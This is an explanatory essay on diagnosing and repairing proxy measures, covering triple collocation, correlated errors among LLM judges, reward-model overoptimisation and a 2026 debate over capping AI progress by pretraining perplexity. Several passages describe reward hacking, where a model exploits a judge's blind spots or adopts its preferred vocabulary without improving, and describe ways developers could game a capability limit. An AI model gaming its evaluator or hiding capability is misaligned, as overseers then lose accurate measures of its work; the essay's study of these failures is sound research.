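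A correction that assumes constant error rates was bound to do badly here because the researchers built in varying rates. The test shows how much damage such errors can do, but not how common they are. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers often design synthetic data to highlight the problem their method addresses, which can make them overconfident about the method's performance on real data.

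### The three-proxy method

A researcher with three measures of the same target can work out each one's correlation with the target from their correlations with one another. Nutrition researchers call this the method of triads, and earth scientists call it triple collocation.

Suppose the school has a test (1), a quiz (2) and homework marks (3). Rescale the target and all three measures to have mean 0 and variance 1, and write each measure as:

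Uᵢ = ρᵢV + eᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the measure's correlation with the target and eᵢ is its error. The method assumes that this straight-line relationship holds, and that the errors are uncorrelated with the target and with one another. The correlation between the test and the quiz is the average of their product:

r₁₂ = E[U₁U₂] = ρ₁ρ₂E[V²] + ρ₁E[Ve₂] + ρ₂E[Ve₁] + E[e₁e₂] = ρ₁ρ₂

E[V²] is 1 because of the rescaling, and the assumptions make the other three terms zero. In the same way, r₁₃ = ρ₁ρ₃ and r₂₃ = ρ₂ρ₃. Multiplying the two correlations that involve the test and dividing by the third leaves only ρ₁:

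r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃ = (ρ₁ρ₂)(ρ₁ρ₃) / (ρ₂ρ₃) = ρ₁²

If the test and quiz correlate at 0.42, the test and homework at 0.35, and the quiz and homework at 0.30, then the correlations with the target are:

- Test: √(0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30) = 0.7
- Quiz: √(0.42 × 0.30 / 0.35) = 0.6
- Homework: √(0.35 × 0.30 / 0.42) = 0.5

Choosing the positive roots assumes that all three measures rise with the target. Two measures wouldn't be enough, because their single correlation gives only the product of the two unknowns.

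McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues derived this formula in *Extended triple collocation* (2014) and applied it to wind measurements from buoys, satellites and a forecasting model. They point out that researchers can't determine the scale of the measurements from the data without treating one source as correctly calibrated. In the school example, too, a test that overstates every pupil's knowledge by 5 points has the same correlations as one that doesn't, so the method can't detect a mean gap.

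### Errors that the proxies share

The formula depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose the true correlations with the target are 0.7 for the test, 0.6 for the quiz and 0.5 for homework, but the test and quiz share an error that raises the correlation between them from 0.42 to 0.62. The formula then gives 0.85 for the test and 0.73 for the quiz, which are too high, and 0.41 for homework, which is too low.

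An error shared by all three measures can be impossible to detect from their correlations with each other. Suppose the test, quiz and homework all use worded questions, so they mostly have reading ability in common, and this common part correlates with arithmetic at only 0.2. The three correlations can still be 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, and the formula still gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, but these are the measures' correlations with the common part. Their correlations with arithmetic are a fifth as large, at 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10.

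Adding a better measure doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the school also examines pupils aloud in the language in which they learned arithmetic. If this oral exam correlates with arithmetic at 0.8, it will correlate with the test at only 0.11. The formula, applied to the test, quiz and oral exam, still gives 0.7 for the test but 0.16 for the oral exam, so the best measure appears to be the worst. The low correlation is a useful warning, but the school needs other evidence to know which measure to doubt.

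*Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women* may contain a real case of shared error. It compared a diet questionnaire with interviews and blood markers. For the vitamin folate, the questionnaire's correlation with the blood marker was only 0.24, but the three-proxy estimate of its correlation with true intake was 0.86. The formula gives a figure this high only if the questionnaire's correlation with the interviews was about three times the interviews' correlation with the blood marker. This could be because blood levels are a noisy guide to diet, as the formula assumes, or because the questionnaire and interviews share errors. Some researchers therefore treat the two figures as lower and upper limits on the questionnaire's correlation with true intake.

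The estimate for vitamin B12 was 1.10, which is impossible for a correlation. Bennett and colleagues attribute such values to chance or to a broken assumption, most often the assumption that errors are independent.

There are other ways to look for shared errors:

- Replace one measure. If the assumptions hold, the estimates for the other two should stay the same. When McColl and colleagues changed the satellite data, their estimates for the buoys and forecasts moved by more than chance would explain, though not by much.
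- Use a measure that works differently. *Validity of the Diet Quality Questionnaire Compared with Observed Intake*, a study of adults in Rwanda, included a record of food that observers had weighed, which doesn't rely on people's memories.
- Change something that shouldn't matter. If the school simplifies the wording without changing the arithmetic and all three scores rise, they share a dependence on reading.
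- Compare the errors directly on cases where somebody knows the answer.

Disagreement also limits how accurate the judges can be, whether or not their errors are independent. If two judges disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85 per cent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning to find every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including sets with correlated errors. But if the judges agree on every question, their accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

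### A gold reward model as the target

Studying how a reward model fails under optimisation requires many human judgements, because researchers have to measure the target repeatedly as optimisation increases. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (released in 2022, published in 2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton avoided collecting these judgements by using another model as the target.

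This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). The researchers used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on 90 per cent of those comparisons. These smaller models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, served as proxies. The researchers then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores.

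The gold score usually rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed the formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Proxies that were larger or had more training data generally did better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

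In this synthetic test, the gold model supplied the training labels, so its scores are the target by definition and the researchers could measure exactly how far the proxy departed from them. Such a study can support conclusions about how a reward model departs from the labeller it learned from, and how that depends on the model's size, its training data and the strength of optimisation.

A study that uses a gold reward model as the labeller can't measure how far that labeller departs from what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this the main limitation of their work, and give the example of human labellers who choose answers that only appear to match their intent. They also warn that the results might not carry over to human labellers because reward models correlate with one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overvalue long answers, for example, that shared error will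 look like accuracy, and the study will underestimate the gap between the proxy and its target. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas people disagree.

Later researchers have built on this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study varied the amount of training data but found no explicit law for its effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, which has log d in place of the second d, fitted these methods well.

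Using GPT-4 in this way also assumes that its judgements agree with people's. A judge is the target by definition only if it supplied the training labels. Otherwise it is another proxy and has to be checked against people. The strong model that Ye and Benton used in place of an expert to estimate robustness before training needs the same check.

### How well model judges agree with people

Recent comparisons suggest that a judge's accuracy depends greatly on what it judges. Ameur and colleagues report an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of expert labels for AI agents' attempts at web tasks. Three model judges recognised between 84 and 88 per cent of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but between 18 and 48 per cent among the longest. Longer attempts may differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

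This can badly distort a comparison between agents. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, but one makes only short attempts and the other only long ones. The judge passes 84 per cent of short successes, 18 per cent of long successes and 10 per cent of failures of either length. It therefore passes 47 per cent of the first agent's attempts and 14 per cent of the second's. If developers correct both scores using the error rates for short attempts, they estimate a success rate of 50 per cent for the first agent but only about 5 per cent for the second.

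A judge's errors also depend on how capable the model it marks is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's own answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. For example, if a judge is right on 70 per cent of questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 70 per cent. Some judges also considerably overrated models from the same company. The paper advises checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers, which is hardest to do for a model more capable than the available judges.

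Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 people on each question. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes that n judges are worth is:

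n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

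The standard here is itself a judgement, and many of the questions were deliberately chosen because people disagreed on them, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of the sentences. But the number of effective votes was also close to two on a separate test in which judges chose the better of two answers.

Weighting the judges more cleverly doesn't solve the problem. *AGORA* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability from the ratings alone, but acknowledges that the judges' performance can be measured only against human labels. Even when given the correct answers, the established weighting methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

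A model judge whose scores are wrong can still rank two versions of a system correctly on average, provided its error rates are the same for both and it is right more often than chance. Training can make the error rates differ. If a model learns to make mistakes that the judge overlooks, its score will rise even if it makes just as many mistakes as before.

Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend random human checks as the default, with a panel of judges as a sensitivity analysis. They also give a version of the three-proxy method for yes-or-no verdicts. In an example where three judges shared an error, the method estimated a success rate of 50.2 per cent when the true rate was 52.5 per cent. Allowing for a stated amount of dependence between the judges gave a range of 41.3 to 59.7 per cent. The amount of dependence to allow for can't be worked out from the judges' verdicts, so it has to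 come from another source, such as human labels.

When no human can check the answers, developers can test the judges on hard questions whose answers they know but don't show the judges. This assumes that the judges make similar errors on the questions nobody can check, although those may be harder or different in kind. Without good evidence for a limit on how much the judges' errors depend on one another, Ameur and colleagues advise reporting the estimate that assumes independence, with a curve showing how it changes as dependence grows, and not ranking the systems.

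## Choosing the remedy that fits the cause

Testing a proxy is worthwhile only if the result changes how somebody responds to the gap between the proxy and its target. The table lists each cause with the sign that reveals it, a repair that works and a repair that would not help.

| Cause | Telltale sign | Repair that works | Wasted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Relabelling the readings on one set of cases reduces the error on another | Recalibrate | Optimise less, or buy a new proxy |
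| Poor choice | An affordable alternative has a smaller error, even after recalibrating both | Replace the proxy | Optimise less |
| Failure under intervention | In a randomised trial, the proxy improves but the target doesn't | Measure the target in randomised trials | Recalibrate on cases where nobody intervened |
| Change of regime | A fresh, unselected sample has a different gap from the reference sample | Observe the target again, then recalibrate | Collect more records from the old conditions |
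| Loss | Cases with the same reading differ on the target, and no affordable alternative separates them | Add a measure of what is missing, or restrict the decisions that use the proxy | Collect more labels of the same kind |
| Optimisation | Selected or trained cases have a larger gap than untouched cases with the same reading | Optimise less, or keep checking the target as optimisation continues | Recalibrate on ordinary cases |

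### Why the wasted repairs fail

Wahi gives a simple case of miscalibration, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does, so choosing the best of more candidates doesn't lower the average true reward. If a grader gives every answer ten points too many, subtracting ten from each score corrects the error, while training less against the grader gives up some improvement and leaves the scores ten points too high.

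Optimising less also can't fix a proxy that is wrong about ordinary cases, like Wahi's Proxy B. The school's exercise books identified four of the ten pupils who knew least, while the quiz identified eight and drawing names at random would find 1.7 on average. A teacher who relied on the books less strictly, say by drawing ten names from the half with the emptier books, would probably find fewer than four.

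Suppose that among pupils who haven't used the revision cards, each extra point on the quiz goes with two more points of syllabus knowledge. If the cards raise quiz scores by three points, the recalibrated quiz predicts a six-point gain in knowledge. But if the cards only give practice in the quiz's style of question, the real gain is zero. Records of another thousand pupils without cards would make the two-point estimate more precise, but the forecast would still be six points too high.

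Records from before a change of regime have a similar limitation, unless the change affected only the mix of cases and reweighting can correct for it.

More labels don't help if the raters all lack the same information. Suppose raters judge a chatbot's answers without seeing the documents the answers cite. Ten thousand more ratings would give a better estimate of how convincing the answers sound, but wouldn't show whether the documents support the answers. A hundred ratings from people who had read the documents would be more useful.

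Recalibrating on ordinary cases does little to correct for optimisation, because optimisation produces cases that were rare or absent before. Wahi reports that one automatic revision of a system's prompt raised the pass rate of its explanations, as scored by a judging model, from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. Checking the judge only on outputs from the old prompt would probably have given little warning of this.

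### A complete error ledger

Suppose a software company trains a chatbot to answer customers' questions. An automated grader scores each answer out of 100 to estimate the score the company's product experts would give. The experts score 200 answers at each of three stages. The grader's mean squared error is 30 on the untrained chatbot's answers to last year's questions, 45 on the untrained chatbot's answers to this year's questions, and 80 on the trained chatbot's answers to this year's questions.

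To divide up the error of 30, the company relabels the scores using half of last year's answers and tests the new labels on the other half. The error falls to 24. The company then tries a grader it could have afforded from the start, one that can consult the product manual. After relabelling, this grader's error is 14.

| Part of the error | Size | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 6 | 30 − 24 |
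| Poor choice | 10 | 24 − 14 |
| Loss | 14 | What remains with the better grader |
| Change of conditions | 15 | 45 − 30 |
| Optimisation | 35 | 80 − 45 |
| Total | 80 | |

Optimisation is the largest entry, but a company that stopped training altogether would still have an error of 45.

The company gets prices for five repairs. For now, we assume that removing one part of the error leaves the others unchanged. Relabelling for this year's questions needs 600 more expert ratings. The grader scores answers to some types of question too high and others too low, and 200 ratings are too few to correct each type separately.

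| Repair | Cost | Error removed | Error removed per £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel using last year's ratings | £500 | 6 | 12 |
| Relabel using fresh ratings of the untrained model's answers | £3,000 | 21 | 7 |
| Retrain the grader on ratings of the trained model's answers | £7,000 | 28 | 4 |
| Switch to the grader that consults the manual | £5,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Record customers' settings, which experts can look up but graders can't | £20,000 | 7 | 0.35 |

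Relabelling from last year's ratings removes the most error per pound. But fresh ratings correct both the same miscalibration and the change of conditions, so the £500 for relabelling is wasted if the company can soon spend £3,000 on fresh ratings. In that case, it should buy the fresh ratings first, which brings the error down to 59. Retraining the grader would then bring it to 31, and switching graders to 21. Recording customers' settings is worth considering only if some decision depends on the last few points of error.

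That order suits a company that may stop after one or two repairs. A company that is sure to buy all three should switch graders first, because a new grader needs its own relabelling and retraining. If it switches last, it may have to spend the other £10,000 twice.

The order also changes if the company plans to train the model more. The grader's scores are right on average for the untrained model's answers but about 6 points too high for the trained model's, and 6 squared is roughly the 35 in the ledger. If that overstatement grows in proportion to the amount of training, doubling the training raises it to about 12 points. The optimisation entry then rises to 140 and the total to 185. If retraining the grader still removes four-fifths of the entry, it removes 112, or 16 per £1,000, and becomes the best first purchase. It overtakes fresh ratings once training increases by about a third.

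Training less costs no money. At half the present strength, the optimisation entry would fall from 35 to about 9. But suppose the experts' average rating of the answers is 72 now and was 69 at the halfway point. The company would give up three points of quality to get more accurate scores, which makes sense only if it needs the scores for something else. If the experts' ratings had peaked at the halfway point, stopping there would improve both the answers and the accuracy of the scores.

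These entries are only estimates. If the grader's errors follow a normal distribution, a mean squared error estimated from 200 answers has a standard error of about a tenth of its value. The standard error is then about 5 for the 15 attributed to changed conditions and about 9 for the 35 attributed to optimisation, so it is probably better to get the fresh ratings first.

### Pacing AI by perplexity

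In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about a proxy for how advanced an AI model is. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, and lower perplexity means better prediction. For example, an average loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

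OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specified milestone. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

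Their targets differ a little. Pachocki wants a shared benchmark for general intelligence, while Kaplan wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan calls it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Using it doesn't require guessing in advance which capabilities to test. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be.

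The measure has already been informative. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to computing power as a basis for pacing, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. The post also notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is a measurement artefact.

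#### What perplexity leaves out

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss can't measure the effects of this later training. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
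|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index, so no relabelling of the loss could separate them. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores higher. Four models are too few to show how large the omission usually is, but the longer record suggests it is substantial. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and nearly all the progress in that period came from the stages after pretraining.

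*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, lists the measures Kaplan would add: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The index that measures capability is also a proxy. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted it from a public index and mostly uses its own benchmarks, so outsiders can't easily check it.

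Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose one.

#### Gaming and comparability

A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look worse at predicting text. 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's argument that a developer could change its training to worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text.

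Much smaller distortions would be enough. If a developer cut its model's probability for the correct token to 1/150 of its former value at one token in every hundred, the average loss would rise by about 0.05. That would hide more than two years of progress at OpenAI's old rate.

This objection is about optimisation, and we can't tell from losses recorded before any limit existed how bad the gaming would become. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. They expect auditors to catch blatant gaming, but acknowledge that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For instance, a developer might have good reasons to stop training its models on next-token prediction.

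Comparing developers raises a separate problem, closer to miscalibration. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 90 on the same passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, so only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's range. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Each company also tests on its own code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared test set.

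#### How a limit would change training

Kaplan also argues that if developers agree to limit only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning. "That may be a more dangerous path," Kaplan writes, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents of unintended AI behaviour.

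This is a possible failure under intervention. Loss and capability have moved together to some extent in years when nobody was holding loss at a fixed level, so the published curves can't show what developers would do under a limit. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods during the limit, then advance very quickly once it ended.

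They favour the proposal anyway, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates. Even a temporary delay provides more time, and developers could add restrictions on other kinds of training later. That seems a fair answer to the objection that the proposal is incomplete, but it is a weaker answer to Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning, because a limit that leads developers to a more dangerous method could do harm before anyone amends it.

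No one can run a randomised trial of such a limit. The nearest substitute would be to adopt the limit for a fixed period while outside evaluators track spending on reinforcement learning and capability after training. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post includes outside checks but neither OpenAI essay does.

### Repairs that interfere with one another

Adding a measure of capability after training would answer two of Kaplan's objections, because gains from reinforcement learning would then count towards the limit. However, developers could keep this second measure artificially low too.

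The school faces the same problem when it adds a rough test of word problems to its accurate test of calculation. In the earlier example, the two skills were uncorrelated and equally variable, and the noise in the rough test was as variable as the skill it measured, so the most accurate combined score gives the rough test half the weight of the calculation test. Suppose an hour's study raises a pupil's calculation skill, and so the calculation score, by 0.1 points, while an hour of coaching raises the rough test score by 0.3 points and teaches nothing.

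Before the school added the rough test, a pupil with ten hours to prepare would have studied and gained one point of skill. Now an hour of coaching adds 0.15 points to the combined score, while an hour of study adds 0.1. A pupil who wants the highest score will spend all ten hours on coaching and gain no skill.

The school could instead give the rough test a weight of 0.3. Coaching then adds 0.09 points an hour, so an hour of studying raises the score more. The mean squared error among uncoached pupils rises from 0.50 to 0.58, still well below the 1.00 it would be without the rough test. This slightly less accurate score is the better choice if pupils will try to raise it. Or the school could leave the rough test out of the score and use it only to check whether the score still means what it did.

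Recalibration can make optimisation harder to detect. The chatbot company's grader is right on average about the untrained model's answers but overrates the trained model's by 6 points. If the company relabels using an equal mixture of the two, it may subtract 3 points from every score. The average gap in the mixture is then zero, which looks like success, but the trained model's scores are still 3 points too high and the untrained model's are now 3 points too low. The company should keep the two samples separate.

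Repairing a grader also changes what the model learns next, so Wahi distinguishes a model adapting to a fixed evaluator from one that trains again after the evaluator is repaired. The company's estimate that retraining the grader will remove 28 of the 35 points is therefore a forecast. Nobody will know what new errors the chatbot will find in the retrained grader until it has trained against that grader and experts have rated the results.

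### Which tests to run first

When time is short, it makes sense to start with the tests that are cheap and could rule out using the proxy.

1. Write down the target and the decision. If the decision depends on whether an intervention works, look for randomised trials of similar interventions that measured the target. Without them, none of the other tests can justify relying on the proxy.
2. Observe the target in about 20 random cases from present conditions that nobody has selected or trained using the proxy. A large error here is a reason not to start optimising, whatever caused it.
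3. If optimisation has already begun, observe the target in 20 optimised cases as well. In the chatbot example, the 6-point difference would be nearly three standard errors, so forty ratings would probably reveal it. If optimisation is still to come, save these observations and make them after the first round.
4. Compare the fresh, unselected cases with the reference records. This takes a larger sample. With 20 answers, the company's squared error of 45 would have a standard error of about 14, too large to distinguish it from last year's 30.
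5. Relabel the readings, using separate cases to fit the labels and to test them. If the error falls far enough for the decision, stop there.
6. Compare alternative proxies, which takes longest because each needs its own relabelling and its own check against the target. Until somebody has done this, there is no way to know how much of the remaining error a better choice would remove.
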